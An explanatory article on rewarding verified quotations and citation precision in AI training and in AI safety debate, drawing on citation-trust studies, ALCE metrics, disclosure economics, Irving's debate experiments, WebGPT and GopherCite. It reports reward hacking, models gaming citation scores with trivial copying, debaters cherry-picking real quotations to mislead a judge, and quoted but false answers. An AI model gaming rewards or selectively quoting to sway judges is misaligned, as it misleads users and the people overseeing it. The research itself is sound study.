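# Rewarding verified quotations and citation precision in AI training and debate

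## What it means to check a quotation or a citation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often attach sources to what they write: a number after a sentence, a link, or a passage in quotation marks. The models also produce false statements in fluent prose, an error researchers call hallucination, and a source gives the reader a way to catch it. Several research groups have trained models by rewarding a quotation or a citation only when an automatic check confirms it. Others have used the same kind of check in debates, where two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, who usually knows less than they do, picks one. Checking the evidence does not guarantee truer answers, because a model whose invented evidence would be caught can still pick real evidence that misleads.

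### The pull of a citation

Most readers do not open the sources an answer cites. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how far they trusted the replies. Each reply had no citations, one or five, and for some participants the links were random ones that belonged to other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and one citation raised it as much as five. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any, under 10%, even though hovering over the citation number to see the address counted as a check. When participants did check random links, they trusted the reply no more than one with no links. This comparison is loose, because people who check may be more suspicious to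 begin with.

Answers with more citations also tended to win when Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 public votes on pairs of answers by models with web search. Developers build training rewards from votes of this kind. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page backed the claim beside it. Supporting citations were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.285 in the team's statistical model), and irrelevant ones almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, and an answer with many links may be better in other ways too.

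Not every group of voters behaves like this. *SciArena* (2025), which covers a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, reports that voters clearly prefer citations that are relevant and correctly attributed. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) confirms that answers with more citations have an advantage in its full dataset, but the advantage disappears in conversations where both answers cite at least one news source.

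Developers often use another language model as the rater to save money. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) tested four such AI judges, none of which could open the sources. They altered the reference lists in answers without changing the text. When they shuffled the web addresses so that titles no longer matched their links, the judges' preference for the answer fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Scrambling the words of the titles or inserting wrong years lowered it by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The judges seem to penalize an odd-looking reference more than a wrong link, although Hou and colleagues leave open how far they respond to validity at all. Human experts, who had access to the sources, marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list, but the AI judges showed no comparable penalty.

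Researchers call undue deference to sources *authority bias*. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a test for it in AI judges, which adds a fake citation to the worse of two answers and checks whether the verdict changes. However, in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding genuine but superfluous references to answers did not sway OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini when it acted as the judge.

### Rewards and reward hacking

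A reward is a number that scores a model's output. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the best-known version for language models, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert calls this signal at best a proxy for the real objective. The reward can also come from an AI judge, or from a program such as a set of tests for computer code. Persuasive wording doesn't sway a program, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that programs measure something narrow. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound derivation.

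Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward used in training while doing worse at what its designers wanted to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two behaviours that they rank in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning, but the owner rewards only cleaning the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although it leaves the house cleaner.

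Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the robot may behave in any way, including at random, pursuing the proxy could make things worse unless one of the two rewards is constant, meaning it gives every behaviour the same value. The proof leaves open whether a given training run will make things worse.

If voters favor answers that look sourced but few of them open the sources, a model can gain votes by adding citations that don't support its claims. An automatic check can catch such citations, but how many it misses depends on exactly what it compares.

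### Four questions about a piece of evidence

A program can check with certainty whether a source exists if the sources come from a fixed collection. This is harder on the open web, because a dead link may once have worked. Language models do invent references, and auditors of released systems measure how often.

A program can also check exactly whether a quotation appears word for word in its source, by searching the source for that string of characters. Someone has to decide beforehand whether a changed capital letter or a missing comma counts as a difference, but the check then requires no further judgement. A *verified quotation* is one that an automatic check has found word for word in the source given for it. Any other quotation is *unverified*, whether it was invented, has one miscopied word, or was never submitted to the check. In some debate experiments, a quote tool shows the judge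 these labels.

A *support check* is an automatic test of whether a cited passage backs a claim. It needs a language model or an entailment model because a claim usually restates its source in other words, which string matching can't handle. A passage *entails* a claim if the claim is true based on the passage alone. An entailment model takes the passage (the premise) and the claim (the hypothesis) and outputs whether the passage entails the claim, as a yes or no in the simplest case. It learns to do this from large collections of sentence pairs, and it makes mistakes. Even a correct result doesn't show that the passage is true, since a mistaken newspaper report entails its own mistaken headline.

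No common check tests whether the evidence fairly represents everything relevant in the sources. Looking up a source, matching a quotation and testing for support all start from the evidence the answer presents, but fairness depends on what the answer leaves out. To test it, someone would have to read the rest of the document and the other documents on the subject, and decide which parts matter. *Selective quotation* is the abuse of quoting real passages that favour a conclusion while leaving out passages that count against it or change the meaning of the quoted ones. Film publicists do this when they put only the praise from a mixed review on a poster.

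### Citation recall and citation precision

The usual way of scoring whether citations support a statement comes from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, ALCE, uses questions from three existing datasets. The system being tested can search a large collection of texts, split into passages of about 100 words. It writes an answer and may cite up to three passages per statement. For two of the datasets, each sentence of the answer counts as a statement. An entailment model called TRUE checks whether the cited passages support each statement.

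*Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their cited passages. A statement counts as supported if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined into one text, entail it.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to. Each citation scores 0 or 1, and precision is the average of these scores. A citation is *irrelevant* if the passage doesn't entail the statement on its own and the statement's other citations still entail it without that passage. In symbols, c is irrelevant when φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1, where φ is the entailment model's verdict, s is the statement, C is its set of citations and c is the citation being scored. A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its statement has a recall of 1. The recall requirement is needed because removing a passage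 can't show whether it matters if the full set never supported the statement. As a result, all citations for an unsupported statement score 0, even if some of them are well chosen.

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) also reports citation F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (twice their product divided by their sum). In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used recall and precision as training rewards, alongside a separate reward for correct content.

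That separate reward is useful because it is easy to get near-perfect citation scores without fully answering the question. Gao and colleagues tested two simple tricks on their own benchmark. In the first, the answer was the top search result, copied whole and cited as its own source. It scored 99.4% on both citation metrics, but it read so little like a human answer that its fluency score was only 20.8, against 66.6 for ChatGPT. Copying just the first two sentences of that passage fixed the fluency and kept both citation scores at 98.7%, but the result contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% for ChatGPT.

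### A worked example

Suppose somebody asks whether a new tram line in the invented town of Harwick got more people onto public transport. A model replies in four sentences with five citations, to passages A to E.

| Statement | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 2011 and is nine kilometres long. | A gives only the year, B only the length | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
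| It cost 340 million euros. | C gives the cost, D describes the station roofs | 1 | C: 1, D: 0 |
| It replaced two bus routes. | No citation | 0 | none |
| According to the town's transport report, "passenger numbers rose by 30 per cent in the line's first year". | E, from that report, contains these words | 1 | E: 1 |

Three of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 75%. Neither A nor B entails the first sentence alone, but removing either would leave it without full support, so both count. D fails both conditions because it does not state the cost and C is enough without it. Four of the five citations count, so citation precision is 80%, and F1 is about 77%.

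If the second sentence also said that the line opened a year late, and C reported both facts while D mentioned only the delay, a human reader would say that D partly supports the sentence. The entailment model cannot output partial support, so D would still score 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and it shows in their comparison with human annotators. The automatic verdicts matched the human ones 85.1% of the time for recall but 77.6% for precision, and when the metric flagged a citation as irrelevant, the annotators agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

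If the second sentence is the original one but D states the full cost, as C does, ALCE accepts both citations and precision rises to 100%. ALCE is designed this way to avoid penalizing the harmless habit of citing two sources for an important claim. *Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) uses a stricter rule, under which a citation counts only if the sentence loses its support without it. C and D then both score 0 because each makes the other unnecessary, and precision drops to 60% even though the answer is better sourced than before.

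The fourth sentence gets full marks under either rule and is the only one that answers the question. The report exists and contains the quotation word for word, and passage E entails the sentence. But passage E is cut off at 100 words, and the next sentence of the report reads: "This figure counts every change of vehicle as a new passenger; on a corrected count, passenger numbers fell by 4 per cent."

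## What theory predicts when advocates can omit evidence but not invent it

The Harwick answer quoted its report word for word but left out the sentence that reversed the finding. Economists call situations like this *verifiable disclosure*, where an interested party can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. In their models, the seller plays the role of the debater and the buyer that of the judge. In the simplest models, withholding evidence doesn't help the seller, because the buyer correctly infers that the missing evidence is unfavorable. But to make that inference the buyer needs a rough idea of what evidence exists, and a judge who has never seen the source text may not have one.

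### Why silence counts against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells apples by the box. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or say something vague, such as "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have got a better price by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. The seller therefore does best to give the true number, even if the buyer will never come back.

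The argument works for any kind of quality. Suppose the sellers of a good product and a bad one made the same vague statement. Buyers would pay a price between the values of the two products, so the seller of the good one would earn more by stating its exact quality. Once that seller does so, buyers can infer that the product still described vaguely is the bad one. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

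Grossman's result assumes that sellers can't lie, that buyers can verify statements at no cost, and that communication is free. It also assumes that buyers know the possible range of quality and know that the seller is informed. In Grossman's example of communication that isn't free, a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give the patient four years' worth of medical school. The doctor could quickly claim to be the best in the world instead, but nobody could verify that claim.

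*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman with N pieces of data about a product, which is closer to the situation of a debater with many quotations. The salesman may report or conceal each piece but may not misreport any, and the buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman reveals everything that matters to the purchase, provided the buyer acts on every report in their own interest and takes the salesman's motives into account.

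The proof relies on the fact that the salesman can always disclose everything. He will conceal something only if that leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as the full data would, so the buyer never underestimates quality. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, and can't overestimate quality in some cases without underestimating it in others. The buyer therefore never overestimates it either. Milgrom calls this attitude extreme skepticism, because the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable.

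### A judge who doesn't know what is missing

An automatic check on quotations satisfies Milgrom's assumption that nobody can misreport the data, but not his explicit assumption that the buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom suggests relaxing the second assumption by making N a random number that the buyer can't verify, but doesn't explore the idea.

A judge who reads three supporting quotations from an unseen text can't tell whether the text contains no other relevant passages or the advocate has hidden three that point the other way. Grossman's buyers, by contrast, can treat a seller's silence as a bad sign because they know how many apples the box could hold. A judge who treated every short list of quotations as a sign of concealment would also punish honest advocates whose sources contain little relevant evidence.

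The disclosure results require a listener who suspects that evidence is missing, and people may not suspect it. In the experiment reported in *The Illusion of Information Adequacy*, 1,261 people responded to a hypothetical scenario, some with full information and some with about half of it. Those with half considered their information about as adequate as the full-information group considered theirs, and felt just as competent to decide. Which half they received heavily influenced their decisions.

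Even a sceptical buyer who knows N loses information when the salesman can't show all the evidence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable. If the buyer has time for two of ten test results, the salesman shows the best two, and the buyer assumes that the other eight are no better than the weaker of these two. This keeps the buyer from being fooled on average. However, the buyer can't tell a product that did well in eight tests from one that did well in only two if their two best results match.

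### When the listener can check only one fact

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask what a listener should do about this. In one of their examples, a job applicant describes two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one former boss. Suppose performance in each job is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the employer wants to hire the applicant only if the two numbers total at least 1.

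An employer who ignores the applicant and always calls the first boss should hire if that job's score is at least 1/2, and will be wrong a quarter of the time. Letting the applicant choose which boss to call, and hiring if the score is at least 2/3, cuts the error to one in six. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. So evidence picked by an interested party can be more useful than evidence picked without them, but only if the listener sets a higher bar. If the employer let the applicant choose and kept the bar at 1/2, the error would be a quarter again, and every mistake would be a wrong hire.

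The employer can calculate the figure of 2/3 only if they know that there are exactly two jobs and how likely each score is. A judge of quotations from an unseen text doesn't know how many relevant passages there are or how strong they usually are, so the judge can see that cherry-picked quotations should face a higher bar but can't calculate how high. Glazer and Rubinstein also let the listener commit to a rule in advance, although they show that in problems with finitely many cases, there is an optimal rule that the listener would want to follow even without committing to it.

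Some error is unavoidable even for a listener who knows all this. Suppose one applicant did well in two jobs, another only in the first job and a third only in the second, and the employer wants to hire only the applicant who did well in both. Under any rule, the probabilities of a wrong decision about these three add up to at least 1, because whichever boss convinces the employer to hire the best applicant would say the same about one of the others. But when there are two facts and the listener can check one, the best rule errs at most one time in three.

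Sometimes the listener should not let the speaker choose which evidence to check. In another example, a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the court can investigate only one of them. Neither testimony alone shows whether the two match, so the lawyer could pick either without revealing anything. The court does better if it has the lawyer state both testimonies in full and then tosses a coin to decide which one to investigate. If each witness could have given any of four accounts, the coin toss leads to two expected errors across the sixteen combinations, compared with three for the best rule without chance. A program that checks only the quotations an advocate submits still lets the advocate choose what gets checked.

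### What an opponent adds

Courts and parliaments rely on a second advocate to bring out what the first one hides. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the conventional view that such competition brings out all the relevant information. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. It is not generally enough if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and scepticism.

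The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, who also study competition between informed parties, restate the condition for full revelation: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Debate between two answers appears to meet this condition, because whichever answer is right, one debater gains by showing the evidence for it. The judge then doesn't have to guess what the other debater left out. This is the best theoretical reason to expect debate to work for a judge who can't read the source.

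The condition fails if both debaters are assigned wrong answers, since neither gains by revealing that. A debater who wants the evidence known must also find it in the text, have room to present it and be able to make the judge understand it. Adding advocates doesn't always help either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies communication games in which adding senders of information leaves the receiver worse off.

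### Two cases with numbers

A small model illustrates the effect of limited space. A judge has to choose between a true answer, T, and a false one, F. If p is the judge's probability that F is right, the judge's log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds start at zero, which means the judge is undecided. The judge favours F when they are positive and T when they are negative.

Each passage in the source text shifts the log-odds by a fixed weight:

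w = ln [ P(passage | F is right) / P(passage | T is right) ]

A passage with a weight of +1 is about 2.7 times as likely to appear if F is right as if T is right, and it moves an undecided judge to 73% confidence in F. Weights add as long as the passages are independent evidence.

In Case 1, three passages at +1 favour the false answer, while two at −2 and one at −1 favour the true one. The whole text gives 3 − 5 = −2, so someone who read all of it would give the false answer a 12% probability. A lone advocate of the false answer quotes only the three passages that favour it, which moves the judge to +3, or 95%. All three quotations pass the check. If an opponent then quotes the other three passages, the judge moves to −2.

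The check still matters here. Without it, the advocate of the false answer could invent a passage at +5. Even after the opponent had quoted everything on the other side, the judge would end at +3 unless someone exposed the invention.

Scepticism could replace the opponent here, but only if the judge had the kind of knowledge that Milgrom's buyer has. A judge who knew that the text held six relevant passages, none with a weight beyond 2 in either direction, could assume that each of the three missing passages had a weight of −2. The total would then be 3 − 6 = −3, which gives the right answer. Without knowing how many passages there were, the judge would have no basis for subtracting 6 rather than 0 or 20.

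In Case 2, two passages at +1.5 favour the false answer and ten passages at −0.5 favour the true one. The whole text again gives 3 − 5 = −2. But if each side may show only two quotations, the judge sees 3 − 1 = +2 and gives the false answer a probability of 88%. The judge picks the wrong answer even though neither side has lied and the advocate for the true answer has played as well as possible.

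The table gives the judge's final log-odds for different limits if each side shows its strongest passages first and stops when it has no more.

| Quotations allowed per side | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | −2 | +1.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −2 | −2 |

In Case 1 the judge picks the right answer whatever the limit on quotations, because the strongest single passage supports that answer. In Case 2 the judge picks the right answer only if the limit is at least seven quotations per side, and raising it from one to two makes the result worse.

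Being sceptical doesn't help the judge in Case 2. Suppose the judge knows that the text has twelve relevant passages and that each side has shown its best two. Each of the eight hidden passages could have any weight between −0.5 and +1.5, so the full total could be anywhere from −2 to +14. In this example it is −2, but the judge has no reason to guess that.

Checking quotations therefore stops advocates from inventing evidence, and an opponent can supply the evidence they omit. Even together, these safeguards can fail when the truth rests on many weak passages and space is short. How often real questions resemble Case 2 is an empirical matter, and researchers have looked for omissions in the transcripts of actual debates.

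The model adds up fixed weights, so it can't represent how one passage changes the meaning of another, which matters for quotations. The Harwick report's 30 per cent rise looks like strong evidence until the reader sees the next sentence, and then it counts for almost nothing. An opponent needs only one more quotation to correct this, though.

### Debating with true pixels

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They tested a simple version in the first experiment on AI debate, which used images instead of text. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

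Two players see the image and the judge does not. One player names the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They then take turns revealing a single pixel to the judge, up to a total of four or six. The program shows each pixel's true value, so the players can't lie about it, but they can choose the pixels that make their own digit look most likely. The judge sees only these pixels and decides which of the two digits fits them better. Irving and colleagues considered this verification essential, because they thought debate works only if the players can't lie about what they reveal. Later experiments have replaced the image with a text that the judge can't read.

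The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. The players were search programs with full access to the judge. They tried thousands of continuations before each move, so they played close to optimally. For every image, the team ran games with each of the nine wrong digits as the liar's claim, and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if the liar won with any of them. They also ran a harder version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

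| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The judge had learned from random pixels and didn't account for the pixels it was shown being chosen by players with a stake in its decision. In the disclosure models' terms, it wasn't sceptical at all. Competition still raised its accuracy by about 30 points or more when the liar had to commit to a digit, which fits Milgrom and Roberts's result for parties with opposed interests.

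The gain depended heavily on that commitment. When the liar has committed to a digit, the honest player can use every pixel to refute it. Without a commitment, the liar can switch to whichever wrong digit fits the revealed pixels. With four pixels, no commitment and the honest player moving first, the honest player won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than random pixels. Moving second helped in every version.

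The experiment has no condition in which a liar alone picks the pixels, so it can't show how much of the damage from selective evidence the honest player undid. It also can't show that trained debaters would play this well, because the players searched for each move from scratch. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík later used debate to train an image classifier.

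The lying player found it easiest to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke. Most of a 5 fits inside an 8, so the honest player needed to show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rules didn't allow. Quotations have the same limitation. If a report never mentions a control group, a debater has no passage to quote that would show the omission.

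### Fitting many weak passages into a short debate

Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They may say whatever they like, but each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If one player claims that a certain pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, the second player can reveal that pixel and win. Leaving the claim unchallenged therefore amounts to admitting it, so even one pixel can support many claims that nobody checks. The team played the game only informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

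The same idea could help in Case 2. The debater for the true answer would state that the twelve passages add up to −2 and give a subtotal for each half. An opponent who disputes the total has to say which half is wrong, then which part of that half, and so on. After at most four steps, the dispute is about a single passage, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues expect this to work perfectly if the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition, but say it is unclear whether it gives the right outcome in general. Real passages don't come with agreed weights, and some, like the two sentences in the Harwick report, can't be scored separately.

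The method also conflicts with two rules that a judge might otherwise follow. The first is to believe only verified quotations. The claim that ten passages point the same way is a summary, so a check for exact wording can't confirm it. The second rule, from Irving and colleagues' own design, is that a debater can win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps debates short, but it would let the advocate of the false answer in Case 2 win by pointing out that one of the ten passages proves very little. Irving and colleagues propose making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that only experiments can show whether such debates work.

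## Training with human raters and word-for-word quotations

Training language models to back their answers with checked quotations began with two systems. OpenAI's WebGPT, described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), browsed the web and collected passages before it answered. DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gave a short answer with a single quotation to support it. In both projects, a program checked the wording of the quotations and paid raters judged the answers. When OpenAI let ChatGPT browse the web in March 2023, it named both systems among its motivations in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023).

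Both projects had links to debate. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, helped supervise GopherCite, and his co-author Paul Christiano was one of two people who suggested WebGPT. In the interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving explained that the arguments in a debate have to end in facts the judge can check. The number of facts that everybody knows is limited, and quotations give the judge more facts to check.

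### How the systems quoted

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that worked in a text-only browser. At each step it received the question and part of the current page, and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The program accepted a quotation only if the text appeared on the current page, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, and then stored the passage with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model wrote its answer using only the question and the stored passages, with numbers pointing to the passages.

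The check therefore covered the passages but not the answer, which restated them in the model's own words. Nakano and colleagues report that when WebGPT invented something, it had usually made a mistake in paraphrasing or combining its sources.

GopherCite started from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The system sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged and gave the model long extracts from the pages this returned. The model then wrote, in this order, a claim in angle brackets, a page title in round brackets and a quotation from that page in square brackets, with per cent signs between them. For a question about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim was "A Great Dane dog", the title was "Scooby-Doo" and the quotation was a sentence listing the main characters, including the talking Great Dane.

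Because of this order, the model settled on its claim before it picked the evidence. Menick and colleagues write the probability of a whole response as a product:

P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

The last factor describes a search for a passage that fits an answer already given. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried that this amounts to training a model to come up with convincing-sounding evidence. Irving replied that the model has at least read the page before it answers, and that finding out whether a quotation is the real reason for an answer requires other tools that look inside the model. Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee that the quotation is the real reason.

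The team used *constrained sampling* to make the quotations exact. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. While GopherCite was writing a quotation, a program blocked every token that would have produced a string of words not found in the pages, so in principle the model couldn't misquote.

The model could still cut text from a quotation, because the rule also let it begin a new fragment partway through. Some of the examples the researchers wrote to show Gopher the format contain such cuts, marked with dots. One joins "The balance sheet" to "best demonstrates the basic accounting equation", which comes several sentences later in the source. This cut does no harm because the later sentence is also about the balance sheet, but a cut in the wrong place could remove a qualification.

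Exact copying was easy to learn. The team prompted Gopher with a few examples, had raters pick out the good responses, and trained the model on about 5,000 of them. After only 60 training steps, it quoted word for word about 75% of the time without the constraint.

### What the raters judged

Both teams asked people to judge whether the evidence supported the claim, not whether the claim was true. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging truth would have been much harder, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and raters who do their own research will do it differently. Checking a claim against a few given passages is a smaller task, with a procedure that researchers can write down. To find out whether Harwick's tram line attracted passengers, a rater would have to find the statistics and understand how the town compiled them, but they only have to read passage E to judge whether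 it supports the claim.

WebGPT's raters compared two answers to the same question. They first rated how trustworthy the sources were and how well each claim was supported, counting a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. They then said which answer was more useful overall, and only this verdict was used in training.

Even with the references provided, the raters needed about ten minutes per comparison. They agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement.

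GopherCite's raters judged whether each response was *plausible* and whether it was *supported*. A response was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters were supposed to mark a response as unsupported if they knew the answer was false or needed more information. They then chose the better of two responses.

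Raters saw the page's title and the quotation, but not the web address, and the instructions told them not to search for anything. The instructions warned that the model was untrustworthy and might even lie in its answer, but said that the quotation was always genuine and that raters should assume Wikipedia is always correct. Between two good responses, raters could prefer the one that took less reading, for example because its evidence was shorter.

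These judgements weren't easy for everyone. In the first round of recruitment, 100 crowd workers rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only 24 reached the required 85% agreement with the researchers. Neither paper compares raters' performance with quotations to their performance without any help, so the claim that quotations make checking easier is supported more by a good argument than by measurement.

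### Turning ratings into a reward

Both teams trained a reward model on the raters' preferences. They used it for reinforcement learning and for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the system writes n answers and shows the user the one with the highest predicted score. Best-of-n sampling needs no further training.

For WebGPT, best-of-n worked better than reinforcement learning. The baseline was a model that had only learned to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to the baseline's answer 68% of the time, but preferred the answer from the model trained with reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

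Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits were useful. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by models trained without reinforcement learning, so it may have been less reliable on the kinds of answers that reinforcement learning produced, which would be a mild case of reward hacking.

GopherCite's reward model learned from 33,242 comparisons. It predicted which response raters preferred and whether a response was both plausible and supported. The team also added artificial comparisons made from a fact-checking dataset. In some of these, the worse response quoted random sentences. These random quotations teach a reward model to reject irrelevant evidence, but they can't teach it to notice relevant evidence that misleads.

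The reward model's input was the question, the answer and the chosen quotation. Menick and colleagues left out the rest of the page so that its score would be based on the same information a human user has.

During reinforcement learning, a program also checked the form of each response and applied a fixed penalty of 2 if the quotation didn't match the source (ignoring capitalization), the title didn't belong to any of the pages provided, the claim or quotation was missing, or the quotation was too short. The penalty was necessary despite constrained sampling because the sampling program was an unfinished prototype.

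Under this scheme, a genuine quotation avoided the penalty but earned no bonus. The rest of the score depended on the reward model's prediction of how highly raters would rate the response. Once a model quotes correctly every time, it can raise its reward only by writing answers and choosing passages that raters like better.

### How good the answers were

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions people typed into Google, and 121 from ELI5, a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the share of responses that raters found both plausible and supported.

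| Training | Natural Questions, first answer | Natural Questions, best of 64 | ELI5, first answer | ELI5, best of many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 50.4% | 80.0% | 36.4% | 57.9% (of 64) |
| With reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% | 46.3% | 66.9% (of 16) |

With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning helped when the system wrote a single answer. With many answers to choose from, it helped on ELI5 but seemed to hurt on Natural Questions. The team suspects that it made the answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from, and that it tuned the system too closely to ELI5, the source of most of the training questions. Raters accepted 83.5% of the dataset's own human-written answers to the Natural Questions items when shown with the evidence that annotators had marked.

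GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when its best response scored below a chosen threshold on the reward model. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of good responses among the rest rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. The threshold filters out responses that raters would probably reject, including many with weak evidence, but it does not filter out misleading quotations that raters would find convincing.

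DeepMind's announcement, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), describes the 80% and 67% as the rates at which the system answered correctly with satisfactory evidence, but the raters had judged only whether answers were plausible and supported by the evidence. When Filan asked how many of the accepted answers were true, Irving said he didn't think the team had computed a good estimate, though he believed false ones were quite infrequent.

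In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred answers from WebGPT's best version to those of the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser. They preferred its answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time, even with the citations removed.

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) independently checked how closely WebGPT's answers followed its sources. Three people labeled each sentence of its answers to 100 ELI5 questions. The documents WebGPT had collected fully supported 95% of the sentences and failed to support 3%. Chen and colleagues also gave these documents to GPT-3.5, which had no special training for this task, and the documents supported 85% of its sentences.

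They also checked whether the collected documents contained enough information to answer the question, using a sample of 20 questions. WebGPT's documents did in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for documents that people had gathered with the same browser. So WebGPT was good at finding passages that could support an answer and at sticking to them. Neither figure measures whether those passages fairly represented what was available on the web.

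### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Raters found 59.3% of its responses plausible and supported. Other raters judged the answers without the quotations, comparing them with a list of correct and incorrect answers. They found only 22.2% both truthful and informative, hardly more than the 21.2% for ordinary Gopher.

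GopherCite scored lower than ordinary Gopher on truthfulness alone, at 22.4% against 31.0%. The comparison favors ordinary Gopher because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and about a third of ordinary Gopher's truthful answers gave no information. GopherCite had learned always to attempt an answer, and the team didn't let it decline in this test.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' instructions hadn't prepared them for slogans and fiction, and they accepted both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true.

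Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem with requiring quotations, which is that a model can't easily give a true answer if nobody has written it down. Most obviously false claims are never refuted in writing. For example, probably no web page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow. The format works when someone has debunked the myth. GopherCite correctly answered that humans use all of their brain because it found an article refuting the claim that they use 10%.

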